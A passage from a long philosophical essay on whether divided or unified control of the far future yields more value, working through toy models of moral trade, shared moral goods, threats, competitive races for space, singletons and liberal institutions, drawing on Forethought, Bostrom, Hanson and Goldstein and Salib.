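Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that a hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that is nearly ideal for a hundred value systems. A hundred equal groups could still gain tenfold from a hybrid that scored only 0.1 on every view, but the future would then be far from mostly great. If the best uses of resources are much better than the rest, even 0.1 on a hundred views may be unrealistic.

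Similar values don't necessarily make trade easier. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who care most about worship but worship different gods, and a third who cares most about the environment. Either worshipper probably has more to gain from trading with the environmentalist than with the other worshipper, because no act of worship satisfies both of them. So we shouldn't expect large gains from compromise just because human values are broadly alike. Two people who want to fill the universe with happy minds, but disagree about which minds or what kind of happiness, may have almost nothing to offer each other.

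### Bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers

How much trade helps people with the right values therefore depends on how many others want the same resources. Forethought's toy model of the distant galaxies, described earlier, makes this precise. Forethought published it in April 2026 and credits it to MacAskill. It calls people with the right values "bodhisattvas", those with incompatible linear values "rivals", and everyone else "easygoers". Bodhisattvas want to fill the universe with diverse flourishing beings, while rivals might want to leave it untouched or fill it with copies of themselves.

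Society auctions off space. The easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, while distant galaxies stay cheap, so the bodhisattvas and rivals buy those. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal wealth, the future is worth B/(B + R). If there are no bodhisattvas or rivals, it is worth roughly 0.

Let p now be the proportion of bodhisattvas among candidates for power, and q the proportion of rivals. With N independently chosen holders of power, the chance that at least one is a bodhisattva or a rival is 1 − (1 − p − q)^N. When there is at least one, the bodhisattvas' expected share is p/(p + q). The expected value of the future is therefore

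p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

The table shows the results when bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one person in 10,000.

| Number of people in power | Expected value | Chance of a near-best future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.04% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | almost 0 |

Without trade, the expected value would be 0.0001 in every row. With trade, it is up to 5,000 times as high, even though the moral view is linear. The chance of a near-best future also rises, peaking at about 25% with roughly 7,000 people in power. A group of that size has a good chance of including a bodhisattva and no rival. Larger groups almost always include some rivals, so a near-best future becomes very unlikely again, but the expected value doesn't fall. In this model, sharing power among a few thousand people improves the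 chance of reaching the narrow target, contrary to step 3 of the argument.

The contrast with a single ruler may be smaller than it is in the model. The model assigns a value of roughly 0 to an easygoing dictator's future, but a dictator with no use for distant galaxies might let somebody else have them.

### Fragile value creates more rivals

A large group's expected value levels off at p/(p + q), so the ratio of bodhisattvas to rivals matters more than how rare bodhisattvas are. If each type were one person in a million, the ceiling would still be 0.5, although the group would need about a hundred times as many people to get close to it. If bodhisattvas were one in a million and rivals one in 10,000, the ceiling would be about 0.01.

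People who want to fill the universe with flourishing beings, but have a slightly wrong idea of flourishing, count as rivals if their plans would lose most of the value. The more fragile value is, the more idealists are rivals rather than bodhisattvas. If value is fragile, it is therefore optimistic to assume equal numbers of the two.

Forethought thinks the two rates could be similar because both types need an unusual interest in distant galaxies. It estimates the proportion of bodhisattvas by multiplying three rough guesses:

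- Between 0.1% and 50% of people are committed enough to doing the most good.
- Of those, 10–50% would reflect in the right way.
- Of those, 1–100% start from the right moral intuitions.

The resulting estimate ranges from one person in a million to one in four. Suppose bodhisattvas and rivals are equally common (p = q), and their frequency is equally likely to fall in each tenfold band of that range. Then each tenfold increase in the number of people in power, N, adds about 0.09 to the expected value, until N reaches about a million. If rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas, the gains stop earlier, at around 1/q people.

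Moorhouse and MacAskill are less optimistic in *Convergence and Compromise*. They expect altruists to be over-represented among people with linear values, but only by a factor of about ten, because others may also come to want vast resources once they are rich enough to satisfy their modest wants. If one person in 10,000 has the right values, their guess implies that about one in 1,000 of those who want distant galaxies does. The ceiling is then 0.001, a five-hundredth of the ceiling in the table, and a few dozen people in power are enough to reach it. Trade still multiplies the expected value by ten, but the future remains very far from mostly great.

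Neither guess rests on much evidence. Most people today care little about distant galaxies, but they have never had the chance to own one.

### Why the best number of people might be finite

So far, adding people never lowers the expected value. That changes if some people are "destroyers", the people described earlier who would wreck the whole future if they could. A destroyer might also threaten to do so in order to extract concessions. Let d be the proportion of destroyers and assume that one is enough to reduce the future's value to 0. The expected value becomes

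p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N].

When N is small, another person might be the first bodhisattva and there is little to lose. Once the group almost certainly includes bodhisattvas or rivals, another person hardly changes the expected share, but still brings a risk of d. The best number of people is roughly

N = ln(1 + (p + q)/d) / (p + q).

With p and q at one in 10,000, as before, this gives:

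| Proportion of destroyers | Best number of people | Expected value at that number | Expected value with a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,500 | 0.19 | almost 0 |
| 1 in a million | 26,500 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 100 million | 49,500 | 0.50 | 0.495 |

Forethought averages over its guesses about the rates and finds that adding people helps up to about 10,000. In its models without destroyers, adding people helps up to about a million. Its overall range is therefore 10,000 to a million people in power, which is far more than one dictator but far fewer than all eight billion people. Forethought concludes that preventing small groups from seizing power with the help of AI is especially important compared with preventing more diffuse concentrations of power, such as rising wealth inequality.

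The upper end of the range assumes that one person could do so much damage, which is probably false. If there is only a 5% chance that this is possible, putting eight billion people in power still has an expected value of at least 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. Anyone who doubts that one person could do this has little reason to limit the number in power to 10,000.

The estimates also assume that the right moral view is linear and that any two people in power differ as much as two randomly chosen humans. They leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the chance that the people who seize it are worse than average. Forethought takes all this into account, and its best guess is that the ideal number is higher than the models' estimates.

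### Paying for something that everyone values a little

If most people are rivals, a few bodhisattvas can't achieve much through trade. The future could still go well if people with incompatible first choices share a weaker preference for something else. That could be a moral public good, which is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it. An end to factory farming is one example.

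In the main example in Forethought's essay on such goods, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Per unit of resources, each person values the civilisations only a thousandth as much as their own simulations. If everyone acts alone, each person fills a galaxy with simulations and gets 1 unit of value by their own standards. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each gets

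1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 units.

So even very selfish people can gain a thousandfold from an agreement to devote everything to a shared good. If people value the shared good m times as much as their private one, a deal among N people is worthwhile only if N × m is at least 1. If m is a thousandth, 500 people would each get only 0.5 units from the deal for each unit they gave up, so they would refuse it.

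Suppose that flourishing civilisations are the best use of resources. The agreement then raises the value of the future from about 0 to about 1, even though nobody in power would choose that use first. A single controller drawn from the same million people would fill every galaxy with simulations. This is a stronger case for pluralistic control than the bodhisattva model, because it holds even if nobody's main goal is right.

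Forethought thinks people might value private goods a few thousand, a few million or perhaps a few billion times as much as shared ones. The number of people in power may therefore need to be just as large.

### Why the shared good might go unfunded

Each of the million owners would do even better by keeping their simulations while everyone else built civilisations. If everyone reasons this way, nobody builds civilisations. Governments usually solve this problem by taxing people, but Forethought looked for a voluntary solution and had little success.

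One candidate is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. A single refusal defeats the contract if everyone has to sign, but if 90% is enough, each person can hope that enough others will sign without them. Forethought modelled such a contract among 1,000 people who value the shared good a hundredth as much as their private one. In the equilibrium it studied, the contract succeeded only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good 1/100,000 as much as their private one, it almost never succeeded, even though success would have given each signer $900 of value for every dollar they paid.

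Advanced technology could make matters worse by letting someone who expects others to propose a deal alter their own mind so that they stop caring about the shared good. Nobody would then ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours broadly shared power under a government that can tax, rather than a world of independent owners. But such a government could also impose the bad common laws discussed in the last section.

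Whether dividing power helps also depends on how people's wants change as they get richer. Suppose each person's utility is √x + 0.1√g, where x is their spending on private goods and g is total spending on a shared good. A single controller would spend 1% of all resources on the shared good. A hundred people with equal wealth and no agreement would spend 0.01%, because they have a hundred sets of private wants to satisfy. With a binding agreement, they would spend 50%. In this example, dividing power reduces spending on the shared good if people can't coordinate.

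Other people give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, however much good it does. An agreement that let each dollar buy more of the shared good wouldn't change how much they give.

People might also agree to pursue the wrong good. Forethought's example is a nationalist who values the good of the nation 100 times as much as the good of the world. This person would rather make a deal with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide, because 1 billion × 100 is more than 10 billion × 1. Even a worldwide agreement could be to do something worthless, such as leaving vast regions of space empty, or harmful, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively. Humans might agree to create happy human-like minds even though other kinds of mind could flourish far more with the same resources.

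If value is fragile, that last mistake could lose most of it. A shared good has to be right in detail, but people might share only a vague idea of flourishing and produce thousands of incompatible plans once they have to build something.

A dictator who follows evidential decision theory might also fund shared goods. Under this theory, people should judge an act partly by what it indicates about events they can't influence. If the universe contains many distant agents who reason like the dictator, deciding to fund a widely valued good is evidence that they will fund it too. Forethought calls this evidential cooperation in large worlds and thinks it could make shared goods attractive even to a single ruler. If so, pluralism would lose much of its advantage here, but the argument relies on a disputed decision theory and on rulers who act on it.

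### Threats

Because a deal only has to be better than the default, people can profit by making the default worse. Ord's mild example is someone who doesn't think animals matter but starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He doubts that such incentives would make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop offering deals that made things worse.

That reply doesn't cover extortion, where the threatener acts first. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he complies, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

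Alice may not want to carry out her threat, but it works only if Bob believes she will, and one way to convince him is to bind herself to it. If she does this and Bob has already bound himself never to give in, the animals suffer and both Alice and Bob are worse off. Technology that makes contracts impossible to break could therefore make threats more dangerous.

Executed threats could do enormous damage because whoever makes them chooses what the victim finds worst. Suppose carrying out threats uses 1% of all resources, and everything else goes to the best possible use. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1, if the worst uses are as bad as the best are good, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If they are 100 times as bad, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than extinction.

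Even threats that nobody carries out can do harm. People with the right values may be less willing than others to make threats, so extortion could gradually move resources away from them. A law against threats would help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree to one, or that it could cleanly separate threats from hard bargaining. They have not studied the problem closely, and there is little public work on it, partly because spreading knowledge about threats could encourage people to make them. MacAskill concluded that convergence and trade put the expected value of the future comfortably above 1%, but he set aside risks of vast suffering, which he called a big caveat.

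The table shows whether Moorhouse and MacAskill expect trade and compromise to produce a mostly-great future under different types of moral view.

| Moral view | If executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources | If society prevents such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling on value, joint aggregation, bads not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Low ceiling, joint aggregation, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Much more hopeful |
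| Low ceiling, separate aggregation | Unlikely, and the future may be worth 0 or less | Much more hopeful |
| Linear, bads not weighted heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is unusually resource-compatible with others | Still unlikely |
| Linear, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Still unlikely |

The verdict for separate aggregation seems too hopeful. Under separate aggregation, one bad star system in 10²² is enough to prevent a mostly-great future, and people can create terrible things without threatening anyone. They might keep miserable digital servants because it is convenient. People with the right values would have to pay every such owner across billions of galaxies to stop.

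The verdicts for linear views may be too pessimistic, because they rest mainly on the scarcity of hybrid goods and leave out the later argument that people with linear values can pool their resources for a shared good.

### When a divided future can be mostly great

An easygoing view needs only a small share of the universe, which its supporters can probably get through trade as long as threats are rare. Linear views are much harder to satisfy. One way is for people with the right values to hold at least half the wealth of everyone who wants the distant galaxies, while everyone else is willing to sell. Another is for a large population to weakly prefer the best use of resources and have a government that can make everyone contribute. Neither will work if the majority bans the best uses, or if value is so fragile that nearly all idealists are rivals and the goods they value in common are not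 the best ones.

Trade also raises the standard a single controller has to meet. Without trade, on a linear view, the controller only had to be slightly more likely than average to have the right values. Suppose again that one person in 10,000 has them, and that a controller with the wrong values would achieve nothing. With trade and equally many rivals, the controller would need more than a 50% chance of having the right values. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's more pessimistic guess about rivals, a 0.1% chance would be enough. If threats were carried out and made the divided future worse than extinction, even a controller who left the universe empty would do better.

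## What one decision-maker can do that many cannot

People who divide the universe among themselves may not get to decide what happens to their shares. If they have to compete, those who spend resources on what they value may lose ground to those who spend everything on growth. Divided control could then waste the share held by people with the right values too, even if they started with nearly the whole universe.

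### A future that nobody chooses

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, illustrates the danger with uploads, human minds running on computers. In one scenario, uploads find it cheaper to hire specialised modules than to do their own arithmetic, talking or even decision-making, and those that outsource the most of these tasks do best. The result could be a rich and intricate economy in which nobody is conscious. In another, workers stay conscious, but the most successful do only repetitive work, so humour, love, art and friendship disappear.

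This is a disaster even if beings who still enjoy such things survive but hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Suppose they start with 99% of all wealth but spend some of their income on what they enjoy, so their wealth grows by 2% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. After about 940 years, they own 1%.

Recent history seems to count against this, since people have become richer and freer for two centuries. Bostrom replies that human desires do not match present conditions. Most people have far fewer children than they could support, and children take years to grow up. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and no economy could keep up with unlimited copying. Assadi gives an older precedent in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Farming replaced hunting and gathering, although early farmers were sicker and worse fed, because it supported more people on the same land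 and farmers therefore tended to win territorial conflicts. Probably few people would have chosen this change if they had been able to.

Bostrom doubts that society could prevent ruthless competitors from arising, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Society could instead change the incentives, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their capacity for enjoyment. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals, and the same selection would then operate between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, with one decision-making agency at the top, could control this evolution. He argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that it won't go badly by default, but he doesn't claim that it will.

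Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists this danger among the "blockers" that could prevent a great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill write there that society could fail to bring about what it values even if nearly everyone held the same moral view. The word "nearly" matters because, as Assadi points out, a group whose members all have the same goal has no collective action problem in the strict sense, since nobody gains by cheating. So when many parties fail to coordinate, it is because some of them want different things, even if that is only more for themselves.

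A future that nobody chose could still contain a lot of value. Knowledge and feats of engineering are useful for almost any purpose, so competitors would probably go on producing them, and on some moral views they are valuable in themselves. But people who want something only as a means tend to produce less of it than people who want it for its own sake. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, someone who wants to own as many books as possible ends up with far more than someone who just finds it useful to be well-read. On a fussy view, an unchosen future would therefore probably fall well short of mostly great.

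### The race for the cosmic commons

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what competition might do to the settlement of space. Colonists send out "seeds", craft that settle a star system, grow there and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in unsettled systems, so whoever arrives first gets them. Let x be the distance between one settlement and the next, T the time between them, and G the average number of a settlement's seeds that survive the journey. After enough generations, the colonists at the very front are those whose strategy achieves

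the largest x/T for which G is at least 1.

In Hanson's model, each settlement at the front launches a great many seeds, but on average only one survives to found another settlement. This average, G, can't stay above 1 there, because some colonists could then give up a little growth for a little more speed and pull ahead. Whatever the first colonists cared about, their descendants at the front mainly care about staying there.

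In Hanson's model, however, racers ignore resources that can't support rapid growth, which may include most of a star's light and mass. He wanted to explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight and matter if aliens have ever passed this way. Slower settlers with different aims might later use what the racers leave, a possibility Hanson left for future research. Selection also needs many generations to produce such racers. *Space races* notes that long-range colonisation would involve few, so competition might lead to different strategies.

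People with good values could also race as hard as anyone else and start using their resources well once they were safe from rivals, as Assadi describes. Because the reachable universe is finite, a small handicap would hardly matter. If carrying instructions for what to do at the end slowed a craft by one part in a billion, it would be ten light-years behind after a journey of ten billion light-years, which is far less than the distance between galaxies. But this strategy works only if settlers can defend what they have reached.

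In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith worried that good values may be inherently less competitive than those of "locusts", which pursue growth and power for their own sake. One commenter guessed that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of expected value, but thought serious precautions would be necessary if defenders lacked a large advantage in space. On a linear view without trade, a crowd and a randomly chosen controller otherwise have equal expected value, so a 20% loss is enough to favour the controller, though gains from trade could easily outweigh that loss.

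### One set of rules, many sets of values

Assadi identifies three ways to stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, and technology that makes defence much easier than attack. If an unchosen future is inevitable without at least one of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither).

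With each of these at one half, the result is 12.5%. Getting it below 1% requires putting all three at about 21%, or at least one much lower. If two stay at one half, for example, the third has to be below 4%. So dismissing the danger takes quite a lot of confidence.

People sometimes coordinate without a government. Assadi gives the example of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, with no outside authority to police them. Hanson (2008), in a later essay on the frontier, also thought the outcome would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A strong defensive advantage would make coordination unnecessary, since each group could live as it liked without fear of conquest. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands were in this position before ships could reach them.

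Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control evolution conflicts with this less than it seems to, because he defines "singleton" broadly. The term covers a democratic world republic, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a moral code that its followers enforce on one another. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom adds that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing unrelated goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton while doing little more than guaranteeing security, and the inhabitants might barely notice it. But a singleton must be able to defeat any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxation and the allocation of territory, so a loose federation wouldn't count.

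Unified rules can therefore solve the coordination problem without unified values. Suppose a hundred groups have equal power, one of them has the right values, and the other ninety-nine would produce nothing of value. If they race for the universe and waste 90% of it, the future is worth 0.001 on a linear view. If they agree on a rule that assigns each group its territory in advance, every group gets ten times as much by its own standards, and the future is worth 0.01. Giving everything to one group at random also has an expected value of 0.01. Once rules prevent the race, unified control no longer has a coordination advantage, and the comparison again depends on trade and on how likely the controller is to have the right values.

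How much else the rules have to do is less clear. Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might not protect the things that make life worthwhile. Ruthless agents might steal from everyone else or grab unowned resources, people's values might drift over generations, and each person might leave it to others to pay for preserving what they all care about. Secure property rights covering all resources would solve the first problem, because a group that used its galaxies for art would not lose them to ruthless agents. Digital minds could solve much of the second by checking copies for errors, although learning and enhancement might still change what they value. The third is the familiar problem of paying for moral public goods.

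Taxes and subsidies that favour worthwhile lives are harder to keep neutral, because someone has to decide which lives those are. A hedonist and someone who values achievement could agree to ban theft, but might disagree completely about which minds deserve a subsidy. Vast distances create a similar difficulty. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could hold together across space if it gave all its colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on. This requires only a little shared value, but every colonist would need it from the start, and whoever wrote the basic laws would have enormous influence.

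A singleton also removes some protections that competition provides. In a world of many states, a country with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its rivals, lose people to emigration, or copy its more successful neighbours. Bostrom notes that none of this would happen to a bad singleton, though a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. He also warns that creating a singleton could increase the risk of permanent global oppression.

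### The liberal alternative

In their 2026 paper *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib defend markets under democratic government as the best way to run even a civilisation that spans galaxies. They ask which institutions tend to lead to good outcomes, and leave open what the best outcomes are. Their favourite analogy is to Marx, who correctly saw several harmful tendencies in early industrial capitalism but did not foresee that liberal societies would respond with redistribution and the welfare state. They think people who expect a bad future without radical action may be making the same mistake.

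One claimed advantage of markets is that they reveal information a planner would need. Much of this information is in people's heads in a form they can't put into words, and it emerges only when they choose among real goods at real prices. A powerful AI could analyse it, but couldn't easily get it without a market.

Markets fail when an activity has externalities, meaning costs or benefits for people outside the deal. Goldstein and Salib expect these failures to become easier to correct, because AI could make bargaining easier and measure harms accurately enough to tax them. They also think harms rarely affect everybody everywhere, while some benefits, such as scientific discoveries, can. They dispute Moorhouse and MacAskill's view that groups with linear values have little to trade. They argue that one group could specialise in propulsion and another in computing, and both would get more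 from the universe. Specialising would increase the total, but it wouldn't by itself give people with the right values a larger share.

Democracy is supposed to supply what markets can't. A ruler who depends on ten generals can buy their loyalty with private gifts. One who depends on ten million voters would have to split the same money into tiny amounts, so roads, research and schools are a cheaper way to win support. Voters can also correct mistakes without knowing the best policy, because they only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. Goldstein and Salib think this will be even more valuable in the far future, when nobody will know which policies work and a dictator might live for thousands of years.

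These are good reasons to expect a liberal society to handle most coordination problems better than Bostrom's scenarios suggest. They are less convincing about the race for space. Goldstein and Salib favour dividing space into clear, medium-sized pieces of private property, even if whoever arrives first gets to keep them. But a first-come rule gives Hanson's colonists a reason to burn resources for speed. Auctioning the territory before anyone sets off would avoid this, if someone could enforce the result.

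They also imagine a hierarchy of federations in which the rules get weaker as the area they cover gets larger. If the widest rules are too weak to restrain a planet that devotes everything to growth, selection could operate between planets, as Bostrom feared. The analogy with Marx doesn't settle this, because industrial societies adapted within a few generations and their poorer members could strike and vote. The foragers who lost their land to farmers had no such institutions. Assadi suspects that modern societies can allow so much choice partly because they are unusually rich and technology changes too fast for selection to catch up, and neither condition has to last.

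### Steering without a destination

Goldstein and Salib criticise two proposals that sound liberal but might not be in practice. One is viatopia, MacAskill's name for a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. The aim is a society that can steer itself well, without first deciding where it should go. In Goldstein and Salib's example, a small group with good morals could seize power and end democracy, with a 20% chance of creating a society with an expected value of 0.5. Keeping liberal institutions would certainly produce a society worth 0.45. If failure is worth nothing, the coup has an expected value of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, but it is the only option that could reach viatopia.

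This is a good objection to maximising the chance of passing a threshold, but less clearly one to viatopia, since people can describe a goal without being willing to sacrifice everything else for it. The example is also no argument for liberal institutions as such, because its result depends on the numbers chosen. If the coup had more than a 90% chance of success, it would have the higher expected value. Goldstein and Salib need independent evidence that such groups usually fail or turn out badly.

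The other proposal is the long reflection, a period of perhaps centuries in which humanity would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib point out that an economy growing at 3% a year becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years. Society would have to prevent such changes while it reflected, probably by restricting AI and space settlement. If the long reflection only means continuing to argue while society changes, it has been under way for centuries. If a superintelligent AI did the reflecting in an hour, society would face a similar choice, because either people would have to obey the AI's conclusions or the AI would have to persuade them and might fail.

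A temporary ban on claiming other galaxies would fall between these options. People wouldn't need to share values to follow it, and they would be free to grow richer in the solar system and to disagree about everything else. But enforcing the ban would take a powerful authority, because a single group that left early could claim a great deal.

### Goods that nobody demands

Markets and elections respond to what people want. Suppose the most valuable use of matter is to create a kind of mind that no living person wants to create. Nobody will pay for one, so the market will produce none. Economists wouldn't call this a market failure. The outcome can be Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could get more of what they want without someone else getting less. A tax on externalities wouldn't help, because no existing person is harmed. Voters wouldn't correct the error either, since by their own standards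 everything is going well.

Goldstein and Salib partly concede this. In their economic arguments, "welfare" means the satisfaction of preferences, and they acknowledge that permanently fixed values would be more worrying if welfare consists of pleasure, friendship or some other objective good. Their proposal to give legal rights to AIs with their own goals would help existing minds that want something, but not minds that nobody has made or minds designed to be content with very little.

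Goldstein and Salib hope that open debate will improve what people want. Someone could avoid unwelcome moral truths by refusing to talk to anyone, but to win followers they would have to talk to others and risk being persuaded themselves. They say this favours progress if open exchange tends towards truth and not merely towards ideas that spread well. That is a big assumption. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that some ideas might be so catchy that almost anyone who considered them would adopt them and then stop listening to alternatives. Bostrom's worry about organisms and firms would then also apply to moral beliefs.

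If there is no demand for a good, a single ruler wouldn't supply it either, unless the ruler happened to want it. So this objection doesn't favour a randomly chosen ruler over a liberal society, but it does mean that a liberal society could work perfectly for billions of years and still miss nearly all the value possible on a fussy view.

### What a majority might ban

Common rules can also prevent too much. Suppose that 990 people in a society of a thousand mildly dislike some activity, and each would pay $1 to be rid of it. The other ten value it at $1,000 each. In a vote, everyone counts equally no matter how much they care, so the majority bans the activity, destroying $10,000 of value to save $990. If the ten could buy permission instead, they could compensate everyone else by paying $99 each.

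If value is fragile, the loss could be far larger. In the example of the hundred groups, suppose the ninety-nine with the wrong values ban the best uses of resources, and the group with the right values can then achieve only 1% of what its territory could have yielded. The future is then worth 0.0001, a tenth of what it would have been worth if the groups had raced, so a world with excellent coordination can be worse than one with hardly any.

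Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people may vote to show loyalty to their social group, and that a voting system designed to give people what they want can produce very different results from one designed to pool their best guesses about what is right. People who find an unfamiliar way of life disgusting might vote to ban it under the first system but hesitate under the second.

Goldstein and Salib discuss two standard ways a constitution can protect minorities. It can give them extra weight, as the US Senate does for small states, or put some questions beyond the reach of ordinary laws, as the Bill of Rights does. They are mainly concerned with AIs, which could reproduce so cheaply that whoever bought the most computers would win every election. They suggest capping the AIs' total share of the vote, limiting their reproduction, or requiring random variation in the political views of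 new ones. Such rules could stop someone from creating a majority by mass-producing AIs, but a majority that formed without manipulation could still ban what it didn't understand.

Constitutional rights tend to protect the freedoms that their drafters thought of, and the best uses of resources may be things that nobody has thought of yet. A general right to do as one likes with one's own galaxies would protect those uses, but it would also protect owners who torture the minds they create. Telling good uses from abuses can take moral knowledge that a divided society may not have. For example, a mind in permanent bliss, with no thoughts or friendships, is close to ideal on some moral views but like a drugged prisoner on others. A controller with the right values would know which uses to allow, and this is probably the best remaining reason to want unified values as well as unified rules.

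## Whether a single controller would have the right values

The upside of unified control depends on how likely the controller is to have the right values. On a linear view with trade, the chance needed for unified control to beat divided control ranged from 0.1% to just over 50%, depending on how common rivals are.

A controller needs accurate beliefs about what is valuable and the motivation to act on them. Conditions also have to be good enough, which means, for example, that nobody has already closed off the best futures. The chance that all of this goes right is

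P(good conditions) × P(accurate beliefs, given good conditions) × P(motivation, given both).

For the result to exceed 50%, each has to be about 80%, whereas 10% each is enough to reach 0.1%.

### Wanting whatever turns out to be best

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways of wanting to do good. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on even after learning that something else was better, she is attached to helping the poor. If she would switch, she wants to do whatever is best, which philosophers call a motivation to promote the good de dicto.

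If only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, a ruler's existing attachments would lead there only by coincidence. A ruler who wants whatever is best at least has a reason to look for it, even if some philosophers find this motivation fetishistic. A ruler who lacks the motivation at first could gain it through reflection.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think many people now want to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Most people want more of the particular things they like, including their own power. If asked to defer to an idealised version of themselves who had reflected for a very long time, they might find the idea senseless, assume that their views wouldn't change, or dislike the unfamiliar person they would become. For example, you might suspect that after countless years of thought you could no longer justify spending more on your partner's birthday than on a stranger's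 needs, but you would probably still buy the present.

Superintelligent advisers would help a controller find the right values only if the controller wanted that help. Politicians today usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Even a willing controller might not follow the advisers' arguments. An argument that would convince someone after a million years of reflection might not convince them in an afternoon, just as it would be hard to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

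### Would reflection lead people to the same place?

The more people's values converge, the less it matters who the controller is. Moorhouse and MacAskill call it "widespread, accurate and motivational convergence" when most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. They consider two common reasons for expecting it and find both weak.

One reason to think a single controller might have the right values is that people already agree about a great deal. But much of that agreement is about things like health and money, which are useful on nearly any view of what matters, and some of it comes from pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

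The other reason is moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that history will seem to lead towards the values of whoever is looking back at it. They use an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which someone on a beach at sunset sees a line of glints on the water pointing straight at them and feels lucky to be in the right spot, although everyone else on the beach also sees a line pointing at them. The trend may also have causes that won't last, such as the economic advantages of liberal societies while human labour is valuable.

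Progress is also less obvious on some moral views. A total utilitarian might regret that families became smaller. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would have over a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against convergence has two branches, depending on whether there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks.

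Moral realists believe that there are moral truths. If they are right, reflection might well lead many people to the same beliefs, but the truth would probably strike most of them as strange or even alien, and they might not act on it. On internalist theories, believing that something is wrong already involves some motivation to avoid it, so people who suspect that the truth would require sacrifices have a reason not to find out. On externalist theories, someone can sincerely believe that an act is wrong and not be moved at all. Charity offers an example of each response, since some people avoid hearing about their duty to give, and others accept the duty but don't give.

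This is a good reason not to be confident that a ruler would act well, but it doesn't show that the chance is tiny. A ruler who had firmly decided to follow the truth wherever it led would avoid both problems. So under realism, the chance depends largely on how rare such people are and whether one would ever be in charge.

If antirealists are right, there are no objective moral facts, and motivation is less of a problem because morality stays closer to what people already want. But different people want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, which implies that a controller has the right values, from your point of view, only if they reach the same values on reflection as you would.

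A single correct way of reflecting might lead people to the same values. But anyone who doubts that morality is objective has similar grounds to doubt that there is an objectively correct way to reflect on it. If people choose their own methods, they may reach different answers to many questions. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are the most pleasant and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently. Others have to decide which goods matter apart from pleasure, at what rate to trade them off, and how far to let reflection change their original views.

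Suppose there are ten such questions, and a controller has an 80% chance of agreeing with you on each, independently of the rest. The chance of agreement on all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

With 20 questions, the chance of a match is about 1%. The calculation should include only questions on which a wrong answer loses most of the value, which usually excludes errors such as giving a good somewhat too much weight. Answers are probably also correlated, which would raise the chance. But a small number of serious and fairly independent disagreements is enough to make a match unlikely.

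In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse noted that some people want the future to keep recognisably human values, while others think a great future would have to be radically different from humanity today, perhaps including who lives in it. Both groups want to avoid an obvious AI catastrophe, but a ruler from either might create a future that seems empty to the other.

An antirealist could hope that everyone will come to value whatever experiences minds find most attractive, but people already value some experiences that don't attract them, such as those that take them out of their comfort zone. Other readers of Moorhouse and MacAskill's drafts expected that after reflection they would want people similar to themselves to get whatever those people wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this expectation to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be a best friend forever,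 because both people may change beyond recognition.

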